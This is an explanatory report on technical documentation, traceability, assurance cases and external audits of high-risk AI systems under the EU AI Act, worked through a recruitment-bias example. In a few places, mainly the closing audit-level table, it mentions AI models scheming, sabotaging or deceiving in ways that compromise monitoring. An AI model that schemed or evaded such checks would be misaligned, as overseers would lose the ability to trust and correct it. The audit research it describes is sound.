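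Winecoff and Bogen describe further benefits inside companies. Developers can search standardised records for a suitable dataset and no longer have to guess how much detail a reader expects. A company can also attach rules to particular fields so that an entry for sensitive data, for example, automatically triggers a legal review.

The main argument for separate formats is that different products can fail in different ways. Knowing which hospitals medical records came from is essential because hospitals treat different kinds of patients. Winecoff and Bogen point out that the origin of program code usually matters less. In one study they reviewed, developers added technical details to a standard form even though the researchers had told them not to, which suggests that the form lacked something the developers considered important. Lucaj and colleagues also warn that their templates will need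 changes for some fields.

A form made for one use can contain better questions. The recruitment checklist by Punzi and colleagues includes a question about what the developers assume predicts job performance. A general form might have only a field for "design assumptions", where a company could write about server capacity instead. But specialised forms are expensive to write and maintain, and can become too narrow. ETSI gives the example of the Model Facts Label, an information sheet that a team of developers, clinicians and regulatory experts made for a model that predicts sepsis. It suits clinicians who use that model but is hard to apply elsewhere.

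The best arrangement would probably be a common core with a supplement for each field. The core would identify the version, the intended use, the origin of the data and the suppliers, and would give the date, sample size and log location of every test. The supplement for recruitment software would add the shortlisting rates of women and men and the length of the shortlist. The supplement for software that reads X-rays would add the share of tumours missed, broken down by hospital and type of scanner. Companies that sell products in several fields would fill in the same core form for each product, and their auditors would know where to look.

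A system that falls between two fields would still cause difficulties, and somebody would have to keep the supplements up to date. Providers might also treat the form as a complete list of what could go wrong. The AI Act reduces this risk, because a provider cannot leave a known fault out of the file just because the form has no place for it.

Developers may find it harder to agree on definitions than on headings. The recruitment company calculates its ratio of 0.88 from the applicants who reach a shortlist. A competitor might count only those whom employers invite to an interview, or leave out applicants who lack a required licence, and get 0.95 from a system that treats women no better. On a common form, both figures would appear in the same field, and a regulator who compared them would wrongly conclude that the competitor's system was fairer. The planned European standard on bias would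 be a natural place to define how the ratio is calculated.

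## Showing that a known problem was dealt with

Suppose the recruitment company's technical file contains the sentence "We found bias in version 1 and handled it." An auditor can't check that without knowing how large the difference between women and men was, what the developers changed, and which result would have stopped the release.

Records can supply these details if they are linked to each other. Traceability is the ability to follow a requirement to the related risk, design decision, test and result, and from any of these back to the requirement. The table shows a chain of linked records for one known problem in the recruitment system, using invented details.

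| Link | Record in the recruitment example |
|---|---|
| Requirement | Article 10 of the AI Act, on examining data for bias and reducing it |
| Risk | Qualified women lose the chance of an interview because the model learned from recruiters who preferred men |
| Acceptance criterion | Decision of 3 February: the ratio of shortlisting rates and its whole 95% interval must be at least 0.80 |
| Measure | Reweighting of the training data in June |
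| Rejected alternatives | Removing career breaks from the data; separate cut-off scores for women and men |
| Test | 20 June: version 2, identified by its hash, on 5,000 women and 5,000 men who were not in the training data |
| Result | 1,100 women and 1,250 men on shortlists, a ratio of 0.88 |
| Remaining risk | Women still reach the shortlist less often; the head of product accepted this on 24 June, with reasons |
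| Monitoring trigger | A ratio below 0.80 over any three months starts an investigation |

Each record gives the reference number of the one before it, so an auditor can start from Article 10 and see whether a record is missing. If there is a test but no criterion, nobody can tell whether the system passed. Developers are more likely to follow the records in the other direction. A developer who wants to delete the reweighting code two years later can look up why a colleague added it. When the supplier updates its language model, the company can find every test that depended on the old one.

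### Two published ways to build the chain

The AI Assessment Catalog from Fraunhofer IAIS, a German research institute, includes a similar chain. Poretschkin, Schmitz and colleagues published the catalog in *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023). The German original dates from 2021, three years before the AI Act became law. The catalog is for developers documenting a system and auditors examining one.

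The developer first rates how much harm the system could do in six areas, including fairness, reliability and data protection. Areas with a low rating need no further work. The recruitment system would probably get a high rating for fairness, since the catalogue gives that rating to systems that control access to essential services or activities, such as university admission. The developer then analyses the risks, sets objectives and turns them into criteria, with a target interval for each measurement. The developer has to justify the chosen targets, since the catalogue doesn't prescribe any, because a threshold that suits one application may be too lax or too strict for another.

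Next, the developer lists the measures taken, grouped under data, model, surrounding software and operation. For each measure, the catalogue requires a written explanation, a test report, a description of a process or some combination of these. Developers who decide not to correct the data, or not to correct the model's results after training, have to justify that too.

In the overall assessment, the developer compares the results with the criteria and documents every deviation, including cases where the system meets a criterion only some of the time. A deviation doesn't automatically fail the system. It goes into a summary for the whole area, where the developer rates the remaining risks as negligible, acceptable or unacceptable and explains the rating. This lets a company report a bad result honestly. But a company could also record a ratio of 0.72 as a deviation and call the remaining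 risk acceptable, so an auditor has to judge the explanation.

In *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act*, Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues (2025) sort the Act's obligations into 11 requirements, divide these into 48 smaller ones, and assign 66 verification activities to them. Each activity is either a control, which concerns procedures and safeguards, or a test of how the system behaves. It targets one or more of the data, the model, the organisation's processes and the final product.

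Fairness has five activities. Two are tests, which involve looking for groups that are missing or too rare in the data and applying fairness metrics across protected groups. The other three are controls, which cover balanced sampling, support for assistive technologies such as screen readers, and involving affected people in design and testing. In the recruitment example, comparing 1,100 women with 1,250 men would be part of applying fairness metrics.

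The mapping covers more of the Act than the catalogue's fairness chapter, but gives much less detail on any one problem. It is mainly useful for noticing when a file omits a whole subject. Of the 66 activities, 53 are controls and 13 are tests. A provider could therefore complete four-fifths of the list without doing anything Buscemi and colleagues count as a test, although they consider both controls and tests necessary.

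They tried the mapping on a system that the Swedish truck maker Scania is developing to detect cyberattacks inside vehicles. Some entries in the resulting table describe finished work, such as a test with artificial attacks, while others describe intentions, such as giving the system a simpler fallback mode. Under fairness, the table records that the developers balanced the attack data so that detection performance would be representative, which is sensible engineering but has little to do with discrimination. The table could serve as the plan for a technical file, but it contains no test results, so an auditor would still need the evidence.

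### Setting the criterion before the test

The date of the acceptance criterion matters because fairness has many definitions. The catalogue lists 19, and a company that chooses among them after the test can often find one that its system meets.

Suppose that, judging by past recruiters' decisions, 1,000 of the 5,000 women and 1,400 of the 5,000 men in a test were suited to the job. Version 1 shortlists 700 of these women and 980 of these men, which is 70% of each group. It therefore satisfies equal opportunity, a definition of fairness that compares only the suitable applicants. But it fails the company's criterion, which compares all applicants, because its ratio on that measure is 0.72.

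Either definition could be reasonable. If the recruiters judged correctly, the lower shortlisting rate for women reflects a real difference between the applicants. If the recruiters preferred men, they wrongly counted some women as unsuitable, and the equal opportunity figure would not reveal this. The company suspects that they did prefer men, which is a good reason to compare all applicants. It can show that it decided this before seeing any results by keeping the decision in a system that records the date of every change.

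### What the developers changed

The developers chose reweighting, one of several ways of correcting training data that Poretschkin and colleagues list. They credit it to a 2011 paper by Kamiran and Calders. The method gives each past application a weight, and the training program pays more attention to applications with a higher weight. The weight depends on the applicant's sex and on whether the application succeeded:

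weight = number of such applications expected if success did not depend on sex ÷ actual number

Suppose 16,000 of the 80,000 past applications succeeded, or 20%. At that rate, 6,400 of the 32,000 women in the data would have succeeded, but only 4,800 did.

| Past applications | Actual number | Expected number | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful, women | 4,800 | 6,400 | 1.33 |
| Successful, men | 11,200 | 9,600 | 0.86 |
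| Unsuccessful, women | 27,200 | 25,600 | 0.94 |
| Unsuccessful, men | 36,800 | 38,400 | 1.04 |

With these weights, women and men both have a success rate of 20% in the training data. The model can still favour men, because the weights balance only the overall rates, and the past recruiters' preference may remain in combinations of details, such as a career break followed by part-time work. The file therefore needs a test result as well as a description of the method.

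The documentation should also explain why the company rejected the alternatives. In a trial, removing career breaks from the data raised the ratio only to 0.75, since other details carried similar information. Separate cut-off scores for men and women could have brought the ratio to 1, but the company would have treated two applicants with the same score differently because of their sex, and its lawyers thought this was probably illegal. Recording these reasons lets an auditor see that the company considered a stronger measure, and challenge the legal advice. It also helps new developers, who might otherwise try removing career breaks again.

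The ratio may be better in version 2 because the supplier improved its language model in the meantime, rather than because of the reweighting. To find out, the developers can train the model twice on the same data, with and without the weights, and test both models on the same applicants. They should also report the accuracy of both. Poretschkin and colleagues point out that some definitions of fairness can conflict with high accuracy when the test data are themselves unfair. If version 2 agrees with past recruiters slightly less often than version 1 did, that could be a loss of quality or the change the company wanted.

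### Calculating the result

The ratio of 0.88 comes from a sample, so the file needs an interval to show how far chance could have moved it. Let a be the number of women on shortlists, n the number of women tested, b the number of men on shortlists and m the number of men tested. Then:

ratio = (a ÷ n) ÷ (b ÷ m)

s = √(1/a − 1/n + 1/b − 1/m)

95% interval = from ratio × e^(−1.96 × s) to ratio × e^(1.96 × s)

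Here s is the standard error of the ratio's logarithm, a measure of how much the logarithm would vary from one sample to another. Statisticians use the logarithm because a ratio can't fall below zero but has no upper limit. For version 2:

s = √(1/1,100 − 1/5,000 + 1/1,250 − 1/5,000) = 0.0362

Multiplying 0.88 by e^(−0.071) and e^(0.071) gives an interval of about 0.82 to 0.94, so version 2 meets the criterion. If version 1 shortlists 900 of the same women and 1,250 of the same men, its interval runs from 0.67 to 0.78, entirely below the minimum. The improvement is therefore very unlikely to be due to chance.

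With only 44 of 200 women and 50 of 200 men shortlisted, s rises to 0.181 and the interval becomes much wider, running from 0.62 to 1.25 as mentioned earlier. That range includes version 1's 0.72, so a test of this size can't distinguish the corrected system from the faulty one.

The company's criterion covers the whole interval for this reason. A system whose true ratio is exactly 0.80 would pass only about one time in forty, whatever the size of the test. A larger test mainly helps a company with a good system. If the true ratio is 0.88, the chance of passing is about 8% with 200 women and 200 men, 75% with 5,000 of each and 90% with 7,600 of each. It makes sense to calculate this before the test, because a company that fails with a small sample will be tempted to try again until it passes.

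The interval covers only chance, so it is no protection against testing the wrong kind of applicants.

### Remaining risk and the monitoring trigger

If women had been shortlisted at the same rate as men, 1,250 of the 5,000 would have reached a shortlist, 150 more than did. Some of that gap may reflect differences in suitability, but the company can't tell how much. The record of the remaining risk should include this number and the reasons for accepting it. It should also list the groups that the test was too small to cover, such as women over 55, since, under the catalogue, developers should consider combinations of characteristics.

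Someone then has to notice if the risk grows. One example of suitable evidence from Punzi and colleagues is an automated alert that goes off when a fairness metric passes a threshold. The obvious alert for the recruitment company would go off when the monthly ratio fell below 0.80. But if 1,000 women and 1,000 men apply each month and the true ratio stays at 0.88, chance alone would set it off in about 12% of months. The company would have a more than 75% chance of at least one false alarm a year, and its staff might stop taking the alerts seriously.

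Over three months, with 3,000 women and 3,000 men, the chance of a false alarm is about 2% per check. If the true ratio fell to 0.72 for the whole period, the alert would go off about 98% of the time. However, women may be at a disadvantage for up to three months before anyone investigates. The company could shorten this delay by adding a monthly alert with a lower threshold.

### Assurance cases

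The chain shows what the company did about the problem, but a reader may still wonder why these records are enough to conclude that the system is fair to women. An assurance case addresses this with a structured argument that a system is acceptable for a stated use in a stated setting. It consists of claims, evidence for the claims, and arguments that explain why the evidence supports them.

If the main claim is about safety, engineers usually call the document a safety case. According to *Safety Cases*, by Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, the practice began in the nuclear industry in the 1950s, and researchers worked out most of the theory in the 1990s. Many authors draw the argument as a diagram. In Goal Structuring Notation, the best-known system, boxes for goals (the claims), strategies (the arguments) and solutions (the evidence) form a tree, and other boxes hold assumptions and background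 information.

In words, a small assurance case for the recruitment system might look like this:

- **Main claim:** Version 2 does not put women at an unacceptable disadvantage when an employer uses it to shortlist applicants for warehouse jobs.
- **Assumption:** The employer keeps the shortlist at the length used in the test.
- **Argument:** The main claim holds if the company measures the right thing, the result is good enough, the test resembles real use, and the company will notice a change.
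  - **Claim 1:** The ratio of shortlisting rates, with a minimum of 0.80, is a suitable criterion. *Evidence:* the decision of 3 February, with its reasons.
  - **Claim 2:** Version 2 meets the criterion. *Evidence:* the test report of 20 June and the log behind it.
  - **Claim 3:** The test applicants resemble those who apply for warehouse jobs. *Evidence:* a comparison of their age, experience and qualifications.
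  - **Claim 4:** The company will notice if the ratio falls. *Evidence:* the monitoring plan and a trial in which the alert went off as intended.

The third claim is easy to overlook in the chain because the chain has a link for the test but none for the choice of applicants. The gap is easier to see in the argument, where the main claim doesn't follow without the third claim.

Hauer's doctoral thesis, *Accountability of AI-based Algorithmic Decision-Making Systems*, describes a real attempt to argue for fairness in this way. The software, from a company called rotable, plans which hospitals and departments trainee doctors work in. Interviews showed that those involved understood fairness as more than the absence of discrimination. For example, trainees wanted to know early where they would be working and to comment on the plan. A small team from the companies involved met every three weeks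 to develop the case, which grew to about 70 smaller claims and 80 pieces of evidence, about 30 of them distinct.

The team then checked which evidence existed. The company couldn't yet provide half of it because the software lacked the necessary functions, such as a way for trainees to give feedback. Producing about a quarter of the evidence wasn't part of the original plan for the system. The assurance case was useful as a list of what the developers still had to build. It is weaker evidence that the method leads to fairer software, since Hauer took part in the work, the method wasn't compared with another, and the details are confidential.

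Most other methods come from safety engineering. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (2026) lists several for systems that use machine learning, including AMLAS, and one called PRAISE that extends the approach to ethics. Many of the applications are to self-driving vehicles. *E-LENS* (2025) describes a process that collects evidence in five phases: requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. A team that follows such a process writes the argument while developing the system, so it can still change the design if evidence is missing.

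### The Nimrod case

On 2 September 2006, the British military aircraft Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan after fuel leaked onto a hot pipe. It exploded, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a safety case, and *The Nimrod Review* (2009), an independent inquiry, examined why the safety case had failed to identify the danger.

The safety case took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to extracts from the report in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. The inquiry found that the people involved had widely assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the inquiry, later said in a speech, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017), that the original manufacturers wrote the safety case without involving the crews and engineers who worked with the aircraft.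 Forty per cent of the risks, including the fatal one, were still open or inadequately controlled when the military accepted the case as complete.

Haddon-Cave criticised military safety cases in general as self-fulfilling prophecies. People wrote them to argue that an aircraft was safe when they should have examined what might make it unsafe. This is confirmation bias, the tendency to look for support for what one already believes, and an assurance case encourages it because the writer starts with the conclusion. A team at the recruitment company assigned to show that version 2 is fair will think of tests that version 2 is likely to pass. The team might never think to test how it treats women over 55, and every statement in the assurance case could still be true.

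A diagram can make this worse. Haddon-Cave had seen some in Goal Structuring Notation that were yards long, and he warned of "a false comfort in complexity". Text has the same problem. Assurance cases often fill documents of several hundred pages (*LLMs as Judges*, 2025), and few readers will notice that a hazard is missing from one that long.

But Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases, which he called invaluable if properly used. According to *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025), the inquiry concluded that a competent safety case would have prevented the loss of XV230. He recommended renaming them "Risk Cases", keeping them short, and having the organisation write them itself with the help of the people who operate the equipment. The British military still uses safety cases. MAA's *MASSC Issue 3*, a manual from its aviation regulator, explains how to structure an argument and has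 a chapter on pitfalls that draws on the Nimrod.

The advice to involve operators applies to the recruitment system too. A recruiter could tell the developers that on a busy day nobody reads past the first ten names on the shortlist. If the women on it tend to be near the bottom, a ratio of 0.88 for the whole shortlist is misleading.

### Recording doubts in the case

*Assurance 2.0* (2020) offers a more systematic remedy for confirmation bias. Good outside reviewers help, but they usually come late and only occasionally. The people writing an assurance case should look for reasons it might be wrong, which engineers call defeaters, as they write it, and document both the defeaters and their answers in the case itself. Writers or reviewers can also produce a counter-case, which is an assurance case for the opposite conclusion. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability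 Safety Case* (2026) describes how six outsiders did this over three months for an AI developer's safety case.

*Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) distinguishes three types of doubt by what they attack. The recruitment company's assurance case might record one of each:

| Type | Doubt | Answer | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebutting: the claim may be false | Women over 55 may have a ratio below 0.80 | The test included too few of them; the company will repeat it when it has data on 3,000 | Accepted for now as a remaining risk |
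| Undermining: the evidence may be unreliable | The script may count applicants who left the question about sex blank as men | A tester recounted the results by hand and found no such error | Refuted |
| Undercutting: the conclusion may not follow from the evidence | Recruiters may read only the first ten names | The testers have not yet calculated the ratio for the first ten | Open |

According to *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), an assurance case is incomplete until its authors have refuted every doubt or accepted that it remains. By this rule, the company can't yet make its main claim, although version 2 has met the criterion. The company has to either calculate the ratio for the first ten names or narrow the claim to employers who read the whole shortlist.

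A short note such as "refuted" is hard to check later. *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) draws on a review of 46 papers to list 16 things that should be documented about a doubt, including who raised it, what assumptions it rests on, why it was dismissed (if it was), what risk remains and what should prompt another look. One example card concerns a drone that uses several sensors to avoid other aircraft. Its assurance case assumed that more sensors make detection more reliable. The doubt is that badly calibrated sensors can reinforce each other's errors, for example in glare. The proposed remedy is to keep the camera from pointing too close to the sun. The card also records that this isn't possible on every drone and that the risk of missing an aircraft remains.

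Gohar and colleagues found that several published doubts amounted to little more than "Unless it doesn't work". Their own form at least makes the writer explain how the system might fail. They have tried it in only two case studies and have not yet studied how companies and auditors would use it.

They also warn of "defeater hacking", in which a company fills its assurance case with trivial doubts, answers them all convincingly and leaves out the serious ones. The result looks more self-critical than an ordinary assurance case but may be just as one-sided.

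An auditor can check for this by listing serious doubts before reading the company's list. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025), which sorts common doubts into seven categories, could help. If the auditor thinks of ten serious doubts and the company's list contains only four of them, the company has probably missed many others. If it contains nine, the company's search was probably thorough, unless the company and the auditor worked from the same checklist.

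### Whether assurance cases are worth the effort

There is little empirical evidence that assurance cases make systems safer. Habli and colleagues, who work on safety cases themselves, found that studies of their value relied mostly on literature reviews, interviews and accounts of individual projects. They accept confirmation bias as a credible objection. They also note that the money could go to other safety work, and that some engineers would prefer detailed standards for each field. They think researchers should compare safety cases with such alternatives to find out where each works better. Experiments are difficult because few companies would pay to assure the same system twice.

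The newer work on machine learning does little to fill the gap. The hospital project showed that a team could find missing evidence with an assurance case, and the drone example shows how a card can reveal a hidden assumption. But an auditor can't learn from either how much more often a system with an assurance case turns out to be fair.

The chain of records is the better starting point for the recruitment company. Annex IV already requires most of the information in it, so the extra work is mainly connecting the records and writing down the rejected alternatives. A full assurance case with 70 claims would take a small team months. A reasonable compromise would be to write out the argument only where the records leave room for dispute, such as whether the test applicants resemble the real ones. A recruiter and someone from outside the development team would also add their doubts before the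 release.

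## How auditors use the file to judge quality across the lifecycle

Suppose a large employer wants an outside opinion on version 2 before it signs a contract, and the recruitment company hires an external auditor in September. The auditor has to find out whether the records in the file are true and whether the system they describe is any good. Reading the file is only the start, because the auditor can check a record only by comparing it with something else, such as a developer's memory, the contents of a server or the results of a new test.

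### Quality and compliance

A system complies if it meets its requirements. Its quality is how well it serves the people who use it or are affected by it, and software engineers divide this into characteristics they can measure separately. For AI systems, the main list of these characteristics is in the international standard ISO/IEC 25059:2023, which extends an older model for ordinary software. The 2023 edition is still current, but ISO is preparing a second. Voting on the draft closed on 12 March 2026, and the European version is scheduled for publication in July 2027.

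CEN's draft standard, *prEN ISO/IEC 25059*, has separate quality models for the product, its effects in use and AI services. The table applies some of the quality characteristics from these models to the recruitment system.

| Characteristic | Meaning in the draft | Question about the recruitment system |
|---|---|---|
| Functional correctness | Gives correct results with the precision needed | How often does an unsuitable applicant reach the shortlist? |
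| Robustness | Keeps its level of correctness whatever the circumstances | Does the ranking change if a CV is a poor scan? |
| Functional adaptability | Learns from data or its own earlier actions and uses this in later predictions | Does the June retraining improve the ranking? |
| User controllability | Lets a user intervene appropriately and in time | Can a recruiter move an applicant up the list? |
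| Intervenability | Lets an operator intervene in time to prevent harm | Can the company stop a faulty version at every employer within an hour? |
| Transparency | Gives the people concerned appropriate information about the system | Do recruiters know what the score leaves out? |
| Societal and ethical risk mitigation | Reduces social and ethical risks in use, including unfairness | Do women and men have similar chances? |

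According to a summary of ISO/IEC 25059 by arc42, a software architecture project, functional correctness needed a new definition because AI systems do not usually give correct results in every circumstance.

A higher level of a characteristic is usually better, but the draft warns that functional adaptability can be an exception, because a system can learn from the results of its own choices. If the company retrained its model only on people whom employers hired from its shortlists, the model would never learn about the good applicants it had ranked too low.

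The draft supplies terms and a list that a company can use to check whether its requirements are complete. The company decides how correct or robust the system must be. A companion document from 2024 gives guidance on evaluation, and ISO is working on a replacement with a set of quality measures.

Compliance means reaching a minimum, whereas quality comes in degrees. The recruitment system could meet every legal requirement and still take a whole day to rank the applicants for one vacancy. But an auditor can't assess compliance entirely separately from quality, because the AI Act requires "appropriate" accuracy, and what is appropriate depends on how good the system has to be for its purpose. The quality model also helps the auditor notice missing requirements. If the company never set a requirement for poorly scanned CVs, the system can meet everything on the company's list and still work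 badly for applicants who send them.

### An audit in order

*Pragmatic auditing* (Benbouzid, Plociennik and colleagues, 2024) adapted the methods of IT auditors to machine learning and divided an audit into planning, fieldwork and reporting. At the recruitment company, planning begins with the scope and criteria. The auditor and the company agree to examine version 2 as employers have used it since June, against the minimum ratio of 0.80 and Articles 9, 10 and 15 of the Act. The company would prefer to leave out the supplier's language model, which suggests that the company knows little about the model.

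Benbouzid and colleagues set the scope of an audit by mapping the system's lifecycle and noting which documents each step should have produced and who is responsible for them. They then select the relevant questions from the European Commission's assessment list for trustworthy AI. Scoping can reveal missing documents or unclear responsibilities before anyone has read the file closely. They also recommend checking first whether an audit is possible, since some companies restrict access to data and code and others never kept the necessary logs.

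Auditors then review the documents to find gaps and contradictions. The head of product signed the approval of version 2 on 24 June, but the release log shows that the first employer received that version on 23 June. The review also shows whether the company's controls would work if everybody followed them, which auditors call design effectiveness. These controls would work, because the procedure requires testing before approval and approval before release.

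Interviews can explain the contradiction. The head of product was travelling, approved the release by phone and signed a day later. A tester confirms this and adds that it happened only once. Neither fact is in any document. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* argues that auditors need such information to find out whether a control works in practice (its operating effectiveness). The paper's example of documented controls failing in practice is the credit agency Equifax, which had risk registers and incident policies before its 2017 data breach but had not patched known vulnerabilities.

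The tester may be mistaken or loyal to a colleague, so the auditor traces a sample of changes through the records. An auditor who starts from the signed approvals and looks for the matching releases can find approvals for work that nobody did. The file may omit embarrassing records even if every record in it is genuine, so to find changes that nobody approved, the auditor has to start from the versions that ran on the servers and look for the approvals.

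Tracing shows that a test took place and that the right person saw the result, but not that the result is correct. The auditor therefore repeats the test of 20 June, using the model with the recorded hash and the same 10,000 applications. If nothing in the process is random, the counts should again be 1,100 women and 1,250 men, and a difference of even one applicant needs an explanation. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) says that audits that reproduce a sample of a company's tests can detect results the company selected because they were favourable.

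An auditor who repeats a company's test also repeats its faults. For example, the company's script might count everyone who left the question about sex blank as a man, or the test might measure the wrong thing. Benbouzid and colleagues therefore let auditors design their own tests where the developers' tests seem poorly thought out, although this makes audits harder to compare.

The auditor of version 2 learns from the assurance case that recruiters may look only at the first ten names, and that nobody has calculated the ratio for those names. The auditor therefore calculates it. The 10,000 test applications were for 70 vacancies, so the top-ten lists have 700 places in total. Women hold 280 of them and men 420. With 5,000 applicants of each sex, the ratio is 0.67, with a 95% interval from 0.58 to 0.77. This is the audit's most important result, and checking the company's records alone would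 not have produced it.

In a finding, the auditor compares the evidence with a criterion. The sample finding in the internal audit paper concerns incident logs that the company deleted under its normal schedule before anyone could investigate. It has a risk rating, a description, the likely impact, a recommendation, management's response with a deadline, and the name of the person responsible.

The late signature is easy to report because it breaks a clear rule. The ratio of 0.67 is harder because the company's minimum applies to the whole shortlist, and version 2 meets it. The auditor can still report that the rule doesn't fit how recruiters work and that the company may therefore have misjudged the risk under Article 9. The company should have a chance to correct factual errors before publication, as Brundage and colleagues recommend, without any influence over the conclusion.

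### What a clean sample shows

The company's log lists 400 changes to the system over the past year, too many to trace one by one. The auditor draws 59 at random and finds that all of them were approved before going live.

If 5% of all the records were faulty, each record drawn would have a 95% chance of being sound. The chance that all 59 would be sound is then:

0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.048

A clean sample would therefore be unlikely if 5% or more of the records were faulty, so the auditor can say with 95% confidence that the true share is below 5%. With a sample of 58 records, the probability would be 0.051, which is just too high. The formula assumes a very large number of records. If there are only 400 records in total and 20 are faulty, the chance of a clean sample is slightly lower, about 3.8%.

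Stronger claims require larger samples. To claim with the same confidence that fewer than 1% of records are faulty, the auditor would need 299 clean ones. If one of the 59 had been faulty, the auditor could claim only that the share was below about 8%. To allow for one faulty record and still claim a share below 5%, the auditor has to plan for 93 records from the start, because adding records until the result looks good would make the confidence figure wrong.

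The clean sample fits the tester's account that the late signature was an exception, but does not prove it. Up to 19 of the 400 records could be faulty without contradicting the auditor's claim, and a random sample of 59 had only a 15% chance of including the late approval of version 2. Random sampling is good at estimating how common a fault is, but it can easily miss a rare one, however serious. So auditors can also examine the changes that look most risky, such as those made just before a big customer signed. They can't count these among the 59, because they didn't choose them at random.

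The result also covers only changes in the log. If a developer altered the system without logging the change, no sample from the log will include it, so the auditor first has to compare the log with the servers. The result doesn't cover faults that the auditor didn't look for, either. All 59 changes could have had timely approvals but useless tests, and a clean sample of approvals provides no evidence about the ratio between women and men.

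### Questions for each stage

The internal audit paper lists the evidence that auditors would need in five phases, from governance to monitoring after release, and gives an example test for each document. The table below adapts these tests to the recruitment system. The paper has no phase for retirement, so the last row applies the same approach to that stage.

| Stage | Question | Document | Check on the document |
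|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Does the company keep to the limits it set? | Intended use and the minimum of 0.80 | Compare every release decision with the minimum, and look for a release that it stopped |
| Data | Where did the 80,000 applications come from, and what did the developers leave out? | Records of origin and filtering | Trace some surprising scores back to the applications behind them; run the filter on applications that it should remove |
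| Training | Is the model in use the one that the file describes? | Hash and change log | Calculate the hash of the model on an employer's system; look for changes without an author or a reason |
| Testing | Did the developers remove the cause of a bad result? | Reports on both versions, including failed tests | Repeat the test with applicants whose details differ from those that exposed the fault |
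| Release | Did the person who approved the release know about the open problems? | Approval and minutes of meetings | Compare the dates, and look for objections that nobody answered |
| Monitoring | Would the company notice harm to applicants? | Logs, alerts and incident reports | Follow each incident to the change it led to; examine some near misses |
| Change | Does the earlier evidence still hold? | Change records and repeated tests | Trace a random sample, starting from the servers |
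| Retirement | Has the system stopped, and what happened to the data? | Notices to employers and deletion records | Send an application to the old system; search the backups for a deleted applicant |

Developers commonly correct a model's responses only to the prompts that revealed a problem. In the paper's version of the check on testing, auditors verify that developers fixed the root cause. In the recruitment system, for example, developers could make the model ignore the phrase "career break" and pass the old test, but applicants who wrote "two years at home with my children" would still lose points.

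Near misses are useful because they show a control at work. If the monthly ratio fell to 0.81 in August, the auditor can see who noticed and what they did. A year without a near miss doesn't show whether the alert works, so the auditor may want to trigger it on purpose.

The auditor can answer the retirement question for version 1, which version 2 replaced. An employer that missed the update may still be using version 1, with its ratio of 0.72, and the company's records would not show this. The auditor can check by asking several employers which version number appears on their screens.

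### Limited and reasonable assurance

The *2009 Auditing Handbook Glossary* (2009) defines an assurance engagement as one in which a practitioner expresses a conclusion to increase the confidence of people other than the party responsible for the subject. The engagement can give reasonable or limited assurance. Auditors can offer either on subjects other than past financial results, and IAASB's *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013) is the international standard for those engagements.

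For reasonable assurance, the auditor gathers enough evidence to make the risk of a wrong conclusion acceptably low and states the conclusion positively, for example "Version 2 met the company's criterion for the whole shortlist." For limited assurance, the auditor does less work, accepts a higher risk of a wrong conclusion, and reports only having found nothing to suggest that version 2 failed the criterion.

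A limited conclusion is easy to overrate, because an auditor who looks at very little will also find nothing wrong. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that 60% of providers have a compliant system and that auditors never object to a compliant one. If a brief audit would catch 30% of the non-compliant systems, a clean result raises the probability of compliance only to 68%. If a thorough audit would catch 90%, a clean result raises it to 94%. The employer therefore needs to know both what the auditor did and what they found.

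One report can contain both reasonable and limited assurance. The auditor of version 2 repeated the shortlist test and could give reasonable assurance on its result. The auditor saw only the supplier's own description of its language model, and so should give limited assurance or none on the model.

Limited assurance also has legitimate uses. The internal audit paper recommends rapid reviews of six to eight weeks when an incident or an unexpected risk can't wait for the next full audit. An employer that learns of the 0.67 ratio among the first ten names may prefer to get a limited answer in October rather than wait until March for a better one.

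### What the auditor's access allows

The company determines much of what the auditor can conclude by choosing what to hand over. The internal audit paper sorts information into four types. Structural information, such as organisation charts, and procedural information, such as test methods, describe what should happen. Operational information, such as interviews and incident records, shows what people do. Technical information includes the model, its logs and its test results. The table combines these types into four common situations.

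| Access | What the auditor can establish | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Documents only | Whether the methods and controls would work if people followed them | Whether people followed them |
| Outputs only | How the system treats the applications that the auditor sends | Why it does so, what the company knew, and whether other customers get the same version |
| Documents and staff | Whether the accounts of different people agree with the records and each other | Whether the recorded results are correct |
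| Full system, with documents and staff | Whether tests give the recorded results, and whether the tested version is the one in use | Whatever the company keeps outside the systems it has disclosed |

An audit based only on documents can still be useful if its conclusion is limited to what those documents can support. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed how OpenAI had tested whether people could retrain its gpt-oss-120b model for dangerous purposes. METR recommended changes to the method without testing the model. When METR reviewed an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by Anthropic's models, it also had interviews and written answers, and it assessed where the evidence was strong and where it was limited.

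Auditors who can see only a system's outputs can learn more about its behaviour than they could from a file, and the company can't mislead them with a well-written report. But they might be testing a different version from the one employers use.

Companies have good reasons to limit access, because a stolen model or a leaked set of CVs can do serious harm. But they can give auditors access without handing over copies. Auditors can work in a clean room, a closed computer environment from which they can't export data, or get access for a limited time and number of queries. Apollo Research, another evaluator, examined the hidden reasoning of two OpenAI models under limits of this kind. The recruitment company could let its auditor run tests on the company's computers and take away only the totals.

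Brundage and colleagues combine access, time and methods into four assurance levels for companies that build the most advanced AI:

| Level | Typical audit | What it may miss |
|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | A few weeks with one system's outputs and a few internal documents | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
| 2, moderate | Months, with logs, interviews and repeated tests | Problems outside the sample; sophisticated fraud |
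| 3, high | Several years, with full access and continuous monitoring | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
| 4, very high | Continuous verification, including inspections of hardware | Entirely new ways of evading the checks |

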